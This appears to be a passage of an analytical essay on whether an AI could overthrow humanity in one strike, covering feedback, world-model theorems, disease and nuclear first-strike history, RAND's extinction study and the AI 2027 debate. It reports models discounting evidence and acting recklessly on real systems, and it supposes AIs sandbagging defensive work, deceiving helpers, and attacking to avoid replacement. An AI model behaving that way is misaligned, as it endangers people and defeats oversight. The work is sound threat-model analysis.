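If an attacker must take all of 100 targets and each attempt has a 90% chance of success, it needs 400 attempts for a 99% chance of taking them all without seeing the results. If it can see which targets are still standing and try those again, it needs only 111 attempts on average.

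But the targets that are still standing can act too. Suppose each survivor has a 10% chance of doing something that defeats the whole attack before the next attempt reaches it. The attacker's chance of success then falls to 33%, even with unlimited further attempts. If the survivors' chance is only 1%, the attacker succeeds 89% of the time. If it is 50%, the attacker succeeds less than once in 200 tries. (These figures assume that any one survivor can defeat the attack, which may be true of a nuclear-armed state but not of most other targets.)

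So success depends on how quickly the attacker reacts compared with its opponents. This favors an AI, perhaps by a lot. Governments take minutes or hours to work out what is happening, argue about it and give orders, while an AI could decide in a fraction of a second. If surviving defenders are confused and can't communicate, their chance of responding effectively before the next attempt might be well below 1%.

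However, deciding is only part of the delay. Machines and people still have to move, and the attacker has to wait for results. Defenders can also agree on responses in advance, so that nobody has to decide anything during the attack. An attack that damages communications may also cut off information to the attacker as well as the victims. Even clear observations can be ambiguous, because a military base that stops transmitting may be out of action or may have gone quiet on purpose.

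Another drawback of correcting errors only after they appear is that this can never reduce the error to zero. For this reason, the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) called such regulation "primitive and demonstrably inferior" in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. In their example, part of a cow's brain responds to a fall in blood temperature by making the body generate more heat, but the temperature has to fall first. Normally, when icy air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its body starts to warm up before its blood has cooled at all.

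A cow can survive a small drop in body temperature, but an attacker facing nuclear-armed states might not survive its first error. It would have to stop a retaliation before it starts, as the cow's skin lets it respond to cold before its temperature falls. To do that, the attacker would have to predict which signs come before a retaliation by people who have never been in this situation.

The attacker could instead spread its campaign over months or years, which would give it plenty of time to observe the results and quietly abandon whatever didn't work. But this would no longer be a strike, and its opponents could learn from experience too. A slow campaign gives the attacker an advantage only while people don't know they have an opponent, because then only the attacker is correcting its errors. The attacker would therefore depend on secrecy, as it did when it ran many plans in parallel.

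The most plausible version of the reply seems to me to combine the two. The attacker could prepare slowly, using feedback throughout, then wait for a good moment and strike quickly. It would have to recognise that moment, but not forecast when it would come. This would require much less prediction, but the strike itself would still be mostly open-loop, with little chance to correct errors once it began. Feedback during the preparation couldn't correct the attacker's mistakes about how people would respond to an actual attack, because those mistakes would show up only during the strike.

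### Does feedback remove the need for a model?

A thermostat uses simple feedback to keep a room at 20 degrees, without a model of the walls, the weather or the people opening windows. Perhaps an attacker that uses feedback doesn't need to understand the world very well either.

Conant and Ashby thought they had proved that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. They measured a regulator's success by how little the outcome varies. If a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state of the system, and the two lead to different outcomes, it could make outcomes less varied by always taking, in that state, the action whose outcome is more common overall. The simplest of the best regulators therefore takes exactly one action in each state. Conant and Ashby counted such a rule, from states to actions, as a model of the system.

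Conant and Ashby's conclusion became famous, but critics think their proof establishes much less. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that their paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. He pointed out that the proof assumes the regulator observes the system's state perfectly. A device that merely copies what it observes would count as a model. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators aren't models, though they described these as unnecessarily complex.

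Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the original proof does not establish the claim in its title. They note that researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their own theorem shows that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as holding and updating beliefs about its environment, though those beliefs may be trivial, as the thermostat's presumably are.

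Wentworth also worked out when a regulator must build a model. It has to make the best possible decisions, receive information in stages so that it must carry some forward, and have a reason to store as little as possible. It must also be able to face many different tasks, depending on later events. Such a regulator can't know which facts it will need, so the least it can store while still making the best decisions is a full set of probabilities for the state of the system. A thermostat has only one task, but an attacker that wants to handle whatever surprise comes up is much closer to Wentworth's case.

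Even the thermostat depends on its designer knowing that heaters make rooms warmer. If someone connects it to an air conditioner by mistake, it will make a cold room colder. Feedback corrects errors only if the controller pushes in the right direction. In a conflict, the right direction may be hard to tell, since the same threat can make one government surrender and another fight harder. An attacker that gets the direction wrong increases its error with each correction.

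*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whether or not anyone designed it to have one. The paper also rejects the older theorem, because under that theorem a regulator that does the same thing in every state would count as a model.

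Their proof extracts the model by offering the agent choices. To find how likely an action is to produce a certain result, you give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can repeat the action 100 times and get the result at most 30 times, or repeat it 100 times and get the result more than 30 times. The agent must commit to one option with its first move, and a competent agent will pick the likelier one. You then repeat the test with cutoffs other than 30 to find where the agent's choice switches, which reveals the probability.

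Let $P$ be the true probability and $\hat P$ the one that the agent's choices reveal. Suppose the agent can pursue goals with up to $n$ successive parts, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction $f$ below that of the best possible agent. Then

$$|\hat P - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-f)}}.$$

With $f$ at 10% and goals of about 1,000 parts, an agent's implicit estimate of a 50% probability can be off by at most 2.4 percentage points. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and recovered a fairly accurate model from them, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The result therefore doesn't seem to require agents to be competent at every goal.

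An agent that only pursues goals it can reach with its very next action is an exception. It needs no model, and an observer can't infer the probabilities from its choices. Balancing a rod on your palm fits this exception, since you only have to keep moving your hand in the direction the rod leans. Taking over the world would take more than one action, so the exception doesn't cover it.

The other gap is in predicting rare events. For an event with a probability of one in 1,000, the same formula allows an error of 0.15 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent could therefore be excellent at very long tasks and still treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible. This matters for a strike because it would consist largely of events that have never happened before.

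The theorem also relies on assumptions that would not hold in a war. It assumes that the environment has a limited number of states and fixed rules, whereas opponents change how they act. It assumes that the agent sees everything and doesn't choose at random. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the requirements that the agent sees everything and never randomises. However, the proof works because the agent has unlimited time and can reach its goals by moving at random, and Cifuentes notes that the result might be false under time pressure. These theorems therefore don't prove that an attacker needs an accurate model of humanity, but they do make it hard to believe that an agent could be good at long tasks in general while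 understanding very little.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. Feedback reduces the number of those properties. The attacker no longer needs to know exactly how events will unfold, but it does need to know what to watch, which way its actions push events, and how soon an error becomes permanent. Richens and colleagues point out that if it can't learn these things in advance, it has to learn them while acting, and it can't learn faster than the world responds.

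### How well AI agents change course

Today's AI agents can adapt quickly to unfamiliar surroundings when their mistakes are easy to see. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules by trying things. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9%. In it, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. He also found that it explored unfamiliar environments better than earlier models and learned how to do so more efficiently. These results refute the claim that AI can only follow familiar patterns. But the games give immediate feedback and have no opponents fighting for their lives.

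Agents do less well when they get no signal that they have made a mistake. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models scored 65% on average in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, but that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. In research work, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

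The difference between the two tests makes sense because a wrong move in a game usually shows up at once, while a mediocre research plan can look fine until someone has spent months on it. An attacker's plan would be more like the research plan. Models are improving fast enough that this weakness may not last, and we can't assume that a superintelligence would have it. Still, the weakness shows that an agent can be very good at correcting errors it notices without being good at looking for them.

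Agents can also see the evidence and explain it away. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes security tests in which its Claude models acted against real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, which was wrong because of a configuration mistake. They found evidence that their surroundings were real but discounted it and carried on with their tasks, which Anthropic judged reckless.

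The models' mistaken belief didn't stop them from getting into real systems, so an attacker can evidently do damage without understanding its situation. But the models also had the feedback they needed and didn't use it, because they interpreted it in light of that belief. A superintelligence would presumably be harder to mislead, but it would still have to decide during a strike whether a surprising observation was noise or a sign that its whole plan rested on a mistake. If it wrongly dismissed the observation as noise, it would get none of the 2.3 bits.

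## Do any weapons work regardless of the details?

An attacker that can't correct many errors once a strike has begun might choose weapons whose effects hardly depend on what the victims do. You can predict what a large enough bomb will do to the people in a building without knowing anything about them.

A weapon can work regardless of the details for three reasons. It may apply far more force than the target can withstand. It may spread without further direction, so the attacker doesn't have to reach each victim. Or it may exploit a weakness that all the targets share. Real weapons can combine these. An infectious disease, for example, spreads by itself and also depends on people's bodies being much alike.

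### Force

The American crew that bombed Hiroshima in August 1945 missed their target, a bridge, by about 250 metres, but the bomb still destroyed about 70% of the city's buildings. An error in the bomb's power would also have mattered less than one might think, because the distance at which a blast wrecks buildings grows with the cube root of its energy. A bomb half as powerful as expected would still wreck buildings out to 79% of the expected distance.

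Details mattered much more three days later. The crew of the second bomber meant to attack Kokura, but cloud and smoke hid the city, so they flew on to Nagasaki. Their bomb was about 40% more powerful than the first, but it killed fewer people because it fell well away from the city centre and hills shielded many districts.

Physicists understand this local destruction well, but the global effects are much less certain. Smoke from burning cities could rise high enough to block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. In 2022, climate modellers led by Lili Xia estimated that the famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. But in 2018, a team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot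 would stay too low to change the global climate much. The global effects depend on how modern cities burn and how high the smoke rises, which nobody can test at full scale.

An attacker with overwhelming force doesn't need to predict how anyone inside the blast will behave. It still has to know where its opponents are, whether the weapons will arrive and work, and what everyone outside the blast will do next. To disarm a nuclear state, it would also have to find the weapons that state could use to retaliate.

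### Spread

Australia provides the best-documented case of people releasing a disease to destroy a whole population of mammals. By 1950 the country had about 600 million wild rabbits, according to *Rabbit Biocontrol*, a page from CSIRO, the national science agency. The rabbits, all descended from animals that settlers had brought from Europe, were ruining crops and pasture. The government's scientists had a South American virus that causes myxomatosis, which is mild in the virus's natural host but deadly to European rabbits.

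Their early field releases failed because, as *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains, they had tried very dry country with no mosquitoes to carry the virus. A disease keeps spreading only while each case leads, on average, to more than one other, and there it didn't. Later trials took place in wetter areas, and in December 1950 the virus escaped from the trial sites in the Murray Valley and spread across south-eastern Australia. TheScienceBreaker's *How to survive a viral apocalypse* reports that it covered thousands of kilometres in under three months.

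The original strain killed an estimated 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, according to *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*. Rabbit numbers fell by less, though still by over 90%, because some rabbits never caught the disease and the survivors had plenty of food and bred quickly.

Within two years, both the virus and the rabbits had begun to change. A rabbit that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus, so milder strains soon replaced the original. Most of these strains still killed 70 to 95% of infected rabbits. Surviving rabbits passed on their resistance.

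Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023), in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, measured this second change by collecting 45 years of trials in which researchers had infected wild rabbits with known strains. They used a scale on which a strain has a virulence $v$ and a group of rabbits has a resistance $r$, both in standard deviations. The share of infected rabbits that die is then

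$$\Phi(v-r),$$

which is the margin formula again, with the virus as the attacker. The original strain had a virulence of 3.4, and Australia's rabbits started with a resistance of zero, so it should have killed more than 99.9% of them. By 1961, rabbits from Ouyen in Victoria had a resistance of 2.85. The margin was down to 0.55, and the same strain killed only 71%.

So most of an enormous margin disappeared in eleven years, although the rabbits didn't understand what was happening to them. CSIRO reports that rabbit numbers were rising again by the late 1950s. By 1995 there were about 300 million rabbits, according to PestSmart's *Key facts about rabbit biocontrol in Australia*. A second virus arrived that year and killed up to 98% of rabbits in dry areas. In the 2000s, rabbits began to develop resistance to that virus too.

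The release greatly reduced the number of rabbits, which was Australia's goal. An attacker might be satisfied with a similar result. If a disease killed 99.8% of humanity, the 16 million survivors might be unable to resist.

Eleven years is a dozen or more generations for rabbits, but a dozen human generations would take about three centuries. Inherited resistance would therefore come far too late to help people against a strike. However, people, unlike rabbits, can notice that others are dying, work out why, stay away from one another and develop treatments. These responses take days to months, and an attacker would have to predict them.

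A weapon that spreads is also hard to confine. In 1952 a French doctor, Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, released the virus on his estate near Paris to get rid of the rabbits there. He didn't need to know where each rabbit lived, but he badly misjudged how far the disease would go. It spread across Europe and reached England the next year.

### A shared weakness

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers with a single faulty update to its software, which many large organisations use to detect intruders. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centres in several American states had trouble answering calls.

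The fault would have hit a bank in Sydney and a hospital in Boston in the same way, regardless of their staff, buildings and emergency plans. An attacker exploiting such a weakness would only need to know that the targets had it.

But the 8.5 million machines that crashed were less than 1% of all Windows computers. Apple and Linux machines kept working, and so did Windows machines that were switched off until CrowdStrike withdrew the update, 78 minutes after releasing it. China, where few organisations use the company's software, largely escaped. The disruption was so large because the software is common in organisations that many people rely on.

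The remedy was simple, but recovery was slow because technicians had to restart many of the machines by hand. Even so, about 97% of the affected systems were running again within six days, and about 99% within ten. Although the fault was the same everywhere, recovery time varied a lot depending on each organisation's equipment and staff. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most of its American rivals were close to normal within a day or two.

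An accident like the CrowdStrike outage is a poor guide to how long a deliberate attack would last. CrowdStrike told its customers within hours how to repair the damage, whereas an attacker would try to stop repairs and might attack again. The outage is better evidence of how many computers an attack would reach, since even a fault in one of the world's most widely used security products missed over 99% of Windows computers. An attacker would have to know which systems lacked the weakness, whether they were enough to organise a response, and how quickly people could get the rest working.

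### RAND's attempt to describe extinction

Michael Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, examined the most extreme version of the problem in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, May 2025). They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

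The RAND researchers chose three threats that people already regard as dangers to humanity. The table combines Vermeer's account with the passages of the study that appear in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Threat | Conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Even all 12,000 or so warheads couldn't hit everyone directly or contaminate all farmland |
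| Engineered disease | Unclear how likely extinction is, but the team couldn't rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, but it's unclear what AI would contribute | Someone would have to produce industrial gases on a huge scale without others stopping it |

The third result came closest to refuting the hypothesis. It is also the least like a strike, because production would take a long time and heating the planet would take longer.

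In all three cases, the team found that an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without people. They thought an AI that lacked any one of these would fail to cause extinction. They also thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

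The study shows the limits of weapons that work regardless of the details. A disease or a nuclear war could kill most people without the attacker knowing much about any of them. But the last survivors would be alive for particular reasons, because they lived on a remote island, shut their gates early, or were at sea. To reach them, the attacker would need the kind of detail that the weapon was supposed to make irrelevant. Some of the people at sea would be submarine crews with nuclear missiles, so the attacker couldn't safely ignore everyone who was hard to reach.

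However, the study considered mainly one threat at a time. The team acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several, so that no single one would have to reach everyone, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that the study gives no reason why a future AI should limit itself to these three threats. It also argues that conquest needs far fewer deaths than extinction. The Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam.

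This is a fair criticism of reading the study as a general reassurance, but the Dutch example doesn't show that conquest works regardless of the details. General Henri Winkelman, the Dutch commander-in-chief, surrendered because he expected the Germans to bomb more cities if he fought on. The queen and her cabinet had already left for London, where they carried on the war. Later that year, German bombers killed far more people in Britain, and the British government didn't surrender. An attacker who relies on surrender has to predict how particular people will react to a threat.

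The objection about unknown threats is harder to answer. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* that human extinction would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have no precedent, which makes any estimate deeply uncertain. A careful study of three known threats can find obstacles to each, but it provides little evidence about a weapon nobody has thought of.

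### Weapons that don't exist yet

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on weapons that copy themselves. They argue that custom living things are hard to build mainly because the language of DNA is hard to understand, and much less because the tools are hard to make. They call trees "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood" and conclude that a mind that fully understood biochemistry could build such factories for its own purposes. A weapon that could copy itself would spread, and its designer could also choose what force it used or which shared weakness it exploited.

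Trees prove that physics allows self-copying factories. But evolution produced trees by trial and error over hundreds of millions of years, so they don't show that anyone could design such a factory correctly without testing it. Lee's objection in Understanding AI, that someone still has to run the experiments, applies here too.

Greater intelligence could save a modest amount of time through faster thinking, and much more by reducing the number of experiments needed. Suppose a project takes five years, with 20 rounds that each require a month of thinking and two months of testing. An AI that thinks instantly but tests at the same speed would finish in three years and four months. If its better designs also cut the number of rounds to four, it would finish in eight months. Fewer rounds would also make discovery less likely. If each round carries a 2% chance of discovery, the chance of staying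 hidden is 67% over 20 rounds and 92% over four. An AI might also run many tests at once, though more laboratories would be harder to hide.

Lee uses the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first nuclear weapons, to show that scientists' ideas had little effect until a government committed enormous resources to them. The project also bears on whether weapons need testing. The physicists had two designs, and they were so sure of the simpler one that it was used on Hiroshima without a full test. They had tested the other in New Mexico three weeks earlier. Their bets beforehand on the size of that explosion ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT, and the actual figure was between 20,000 and 25,000 tons.

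So a weapon can work the first time it is used without its makers predicting its power accurately. Nearly every bet in that range would have meant a devastating weapon. The bet on zero was the important one because it allowed for a mistake in the physics, and the team ran the test to rule that out. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly cite the Hiroshima bomb as a weapon that worked without a rehearsal, but its makers were confident in it because of years of experiments on the parts and materials, in a project that employed about 130,000 people at its peak.

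The project was also hard to hide completely. Soviet spies got inside it, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had already guessed in 1942 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because their journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. But Japan's leaders did not see the attack coming, so some people can detect a project while its victims remain unaware.

It's still unclear how many experiments a superintelligence would need. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their figure of less than a week for DNA as a "wild guess". Their critics can't rule out a weapon that is simple to design once someone understands the principle. But an attacker that hasn't tested a new weapon would be relying on its own understanding where nobody has any experience. Even if the weapon made other predictions unnecessary, the attacker would still have to predict correctly that it would work.

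### When the victims have new technology too

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about superhuman AI. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 kills most of humanity in 2030 with engineered diseases that spread unnoticed, and drones then hunt down the survivors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the scenario gives the attacker astonishing technology but leaves everyone else's defences roughly as they are today, even though people in the scenario have cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

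Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argues that a world with such medicine could probably stop an airborne disease. He estimates that better air filtering and ventilation could reduce transmission fourfold, telling people at once that they are infected could reduce it threefold, and strengthening the immune system could reduce it by half as much again as it otherwise would, a factor of 1.5. Together these make

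$$4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18.$$

Measles is one of the most infectious diseases, and in a population with no immunity, each case infects about 12 to 18 other people. Cutting transmission by a factor of 18 would bring that number to one or below, so the disease would die out. Sensors that detect unfamiliar genetic material in the air could also raise the alarm before a disease had spread far, which would defeat the scenario's plan to infect almost everybody in secret.

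Multiplying the factors assumes that people adopt all three defences widely and that all three work. If the warnings to infected people fail, the total reduction is only sixfold, and each case of measles still leads to two or three more. Buterin names three preconditions for his argument. Local authorities that the attacker doesn't control must run the defences, the attacker must be unable to hack them all at once, and it must not have persuaded people that they don't need protection.

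The second precondition concerns a shared weakness, such as a fault that could switch off every city's sensors if they all bought the same ones from the same supplier. Buterin admits he is more optimistic about computer security than most specialists. He expects AI to help developers of important software find flaws before release, eventually giving defenders the advantage. On persuasion, he suggests giving people AI advisers loyal to them, starting with politicians and other main decision-makers.

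He argues that a high chance of partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. He doesn't claim that humans would win easily. Suppose the AI values complete control at 1, defeat at 0, and its present position at $v$. It gains from attacking only if its chance of success is greater than $v$. If $v$ is 0.9, defences that reduced its chance of success to 80% would be enough to deter it, even though they would probably fail if it attacked.

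This deterrent depends on the AI having something to lose. If it expects its makers to replace it next month, $v$ may be close to zero, and an attack with a small chance of success might look worthwhile. Defences would then make the strike less likely to succeed without deterring the AI from attempting it.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that the defences would come from the same AIs that were planning the attack. If the leading AIs are all hostile, they could quietly do poor work on the projects that would stop them while working conspicuously on others. He also thought that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would probably lose. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, was more hopeful. He argued that a six-month lag hardly matters if installing new technology across the world takes years, and that human experts could become suspicious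 if an AI kept missing good ideas for defence.

Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be "a lot less... clean" than the scenario, and that he could imagine a messy war in place of a sudden biological attack. He still expected the AI to win. If he is right, humanity may be no safer, but the AI would win by fighting and adapting to what people did, rather than by using a weapon that works regardless of the details.

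### What the attacker needs to keep

A weapon that works regardless of the differences between its victims does not spare the things the attacker needs. RAND's team considered an AI that releases a disease from drones, and concluded that once enough people had died, the infrastructure the AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Data centres typically keep enough fuel to run their backup generators for a few days, after which they need the power grid, and someone has to keep it running.

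The damage differs with the weapon. Nuclear explosions destroy machines as well as people, and can also disable electronics far away. A disease leaves the machines intact but kills the people who repair them. An attack through a flaw in widely used software leaves people alive to start fixing it, and it may also bring down computers the attacker is using.

An AI would have particular trouble replacing its chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, using parts from thousands of suppliers. Most of the factories that use those machines are in Taiwan. An attack that left the buildings standing could still stop production if it killed the engineers or cut off the suppliers.

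In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 has robots build factories and solar panels before it attacks, so it no longer needs people. This is probably the most plausible way for an AI to survive its own strike, but it takes years, and people can see it happening and have to go along with it. Companies might do so, as Karnofsky expects, because the robots are profitable.

An AI that didn't care about its own future could attack sooner. But if it wanted to kill everyone, it would still have to function long enough to reach the isolated communities that survived the first attack. RAND listed operating without people among its four requirements for this reason. An AI that wanted only to cause as much destruction as possible wouldn't have to keep functioning that long, and neither would an AI used by people for the same purpose.

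Any other attacker without a robot economy would have to spare the people and infrastructure it needs. It would have to know which power stations supply its computers, which technicians keep them running, who feeds those technicians, and whether the technicians would keep working after seeing what had happened to everyone else.

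## What do past first strikes, planned and real, show?

Nobody has tried to defeat humanity in one blow, but for decades American and Soviet planners studied something close, a disarming first strike. This is a surprise nuclear attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before anyone can fire them. It would have to work the first time, without a rehearsal, against people who had spent years preparing for it. Much of the debate over whether one could succeed is public.

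A first strike has to destroy nearly all of the target's nuclear weapons to prevent devastating retaliation. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter explained that a country deters attack only if it can hit back after suffering one. Even an attack that destroys 95% of 1,000 missiles leaves 50, enough to destroy the attacker's largest cities.

### A thousand silos

Suppose an attacker wants to destroy 1,000 missiles, each in its own silo, an underground concrete shaft built to withstand nearby explosions. It fires two weapons at each silo, and each weapon has an 80% chance of success. If their failures are independent, both fail 4% of the time. On average, the attacker destroys 96% of the silos and 40 survive.

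Luck hardly changes that total, since between about 28 and 52 silos would survive in 95% of such attacks. The planner can forecast quite well how many silos will survive, but not which ones. The attack would predictably fail, because the chance of destroying all 1,000 silos is less than one in a hundred quadrillion. Even a third weapon for each silo would leave eight standing on average.

Now suppose the planner is wrong about the winds over the target, so every weapon lands off to the same side and has only a 50% chance of success. About 250 silos survive. If the planner thinks such a mistake has a 10% chance, the expected number of survivors rises only from 40 to 61. But the actual number will probably be close to either 40 or 250, because the mistake affects all of the weapons or none of them.

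### What no test could remove

In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system. Simple calculations suggested that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy nearly 90% of America's 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos. Americans called this the "window of vulnerability", and it became the main argument for building new missiles.

John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin had already criticised such calculations in a 1976 article, *Strategic Vulnerability*. They argued that the usual figures left out operational problems that an attacker would have to take seriously. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, then worked out how much such problems might matter. (Matthew Bunn is the same researcher who later wrote about guards at nuclear sites.)

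They distinguished between errors that vary by warhead and errors that all the warheads share. With 2,000 warheads, the varying errors largely cancel out, just as 2,000 rolls of a die give a predictable average. A shared error gives "only a single trial", like one roll of the die, and can easily turn out badly.

Several possible shared errors could not be tested realistically. Gravity varies slightly from place to place, and neither superpower had fired a missile along the routes a war would use. American test warheads came down over a Pacific lagoon with some of the calmest air in the world. Nobody had exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so even American engineers could only estimate how strong their own silos were. Nor had anyone tested "fratricide", in which one explosion wrecks warheads that arrive after it. The attack would also require several hundred people to act on time, and no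 one could be sure how they would behave.

The table shows the share of silos that Bunn and Tsipis expected a two-warhead attack to destroy. Each row adds its assumption to those above it.

| Assumption | No shared aiming error | Large shared aiming error |
|---|---|---|
| Every weapon works | 86% | 63% |
| Only 75% of weapons work | 72% | 50% |
| Slight fratricide | 65% | 45% |
| Other estimates all turn out somewhat too favourable | 45% | 31% |

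So anywhere from 140 to 690 missiles could be left. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that such an attack would probably destroy between 50% and 90% of the missiles, and that quoting a single precise figure was "grotesquely misleading".

The bottom row is pessimistic, as they acknowledged, since everything is unlikely to go wrong together. But someone who is risking a whole country on an attack has to consider the worst plausible result as well as the expected one. The attack fails to disarm the United States even in the top row, so the plan was bad even before accounting for uncertainty.

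The same article contains good evidence for the margin reply, drawn from engineering rather than from an analogy with chess. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that if Soviet warheads became twice as accurate, the attack would destroy over 80% of the silos even with some fratricide and unfavourable errors. A weapon twice as accurate as it needs to be can still work if it is 10 or 20% less accurate than its makers believe.

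Better aim wouldn't help against submarines at sea, however. It also wouldn't help the attacker predict whether American leaders would fire their missiles in the nearly 30 minutes between detecting the launch and the first explosions over the silos. Bombers and missiles protected each other, because an attack fast enough to catch the bombers on the ground would have alerted the missile crews more than 15 minutes before the slower warheads reached the silos. Bunn and Tsipis called the technical uncertainties "only the tip of the iceberg", and most of the other uncertainties concerned how the victim would react.

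Planners had further reason for caution because their weapons might not work. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 1985) describes four attempts in the late 1960s to launch a Minuteman missile from an operational silo, all of which failed. The United States usually moved these missiles to a range in California before testing them. Former defence secretary James Schlesinger told the Senate in 1982 that the possibility of major technical failure "would tend to dominate any outcome".

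American analysts were also wrong about the Soviet weapons. Leitenberg reports that by late 1980, intelligence officials had cut their estimate of the explosive power of one important type of warhead to a sixth of the original figure. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that the United States seriously overestimated Soviet missiles and that the window never existed. Soviet planners presumably knew their own missiles better, but the American error shows how wrong a rich, worried and well-informed government can be about an opponent it has watched for decades.

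Some people who feared a Soviet first strike thought it could succeed without destroying every American weapon. Paul Nitze, a former senior official, argued that the Soviet Union could destroy most of America's land-based missiles and keep enough weapons in reserve to threaten its cities. American leaders would then, he thought, be too frightened to use their remaining weapons. His opponents replied that the Soviets couldn't assume those leaders would hold back. Nitze's version requires less destruction, but the attacker must correctly predict what a few people will do under extreme stress.

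### When the odds improved

After the Cold War, Russia's nuclear forces shrank and decayed while American weapons improved. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) argued that the United States was close to being able to destroy all of Russia's or China's long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike. (MAD, or mutual assured destruction, means that each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.) Their simulated attack on Russia used 2,890 warheads against 799 targets, or about 3.6 per target.

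They also tested, as Bunn and Tsipis would have wanted them to, what would happen if American weapons were less accurate and less reliable than expected. They concluded that a surprise attack would have a reasonable chance of success if Russian forces were at normal peacetime readiness, but would probably fail if Russia had put them on alert.

James Wirtz, a national security specialist, objected in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007) that the model's assumptions predetermined its result. In the model, Russia's submarines were in port, its mobile missiles were at their bases, and it couldn't launch anything before the first warheads landed. Assuming less accurate weapons doesn't correct for errors in assumptions like these.

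Wirtz also pointed out that an attacker has no strong reason to take such a risk in calm times, when the victim may be unprepared. A crisis gives it a reason, but also leads the victim to send submarines to sea and disperse its missiles. He thought leaders would need "nerves of steel or brains of lead" to attack on assumptions like these. In the same exchange, the political scientist Tom Sauer argued that one accurate weapon is enough to deter an attacker that can't destroy it.

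Lieber and Press replied that leaders have often accepted much greater risks than losing a city. Germany did in 1914, as did Japan in 1941, when it attacked a country with several times its population and output. In the 1950s the United States planned to launch an enormous nuclear attack on the whole Communist bloc if a Soviet invasion of Europe appeared imminent, although its leaders were never certain they could avoid retaliation.

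Wirtz gives good reasons to doubt that a disarming strike would be robust, but Lieber and Press give good reasons to think someone might try one anyway. If an attacker can be overconfident or desperate, the predictability objection offers less protection than it seems to, even if it is correct.

In a 2017 article, which they summarised in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. If each warhead succeeded or failed independently, firing two at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 silos standing in 1985 and two in 2017. They still thought that countries could protect their nuclear forces, though weaker countries would find it hard.

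### Could AI find the weapons that hide?

Accuracy helps only against weapons in fixed positions. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive by hiding, so to destroy them all, an attacker has to know where every one is at about the same time.

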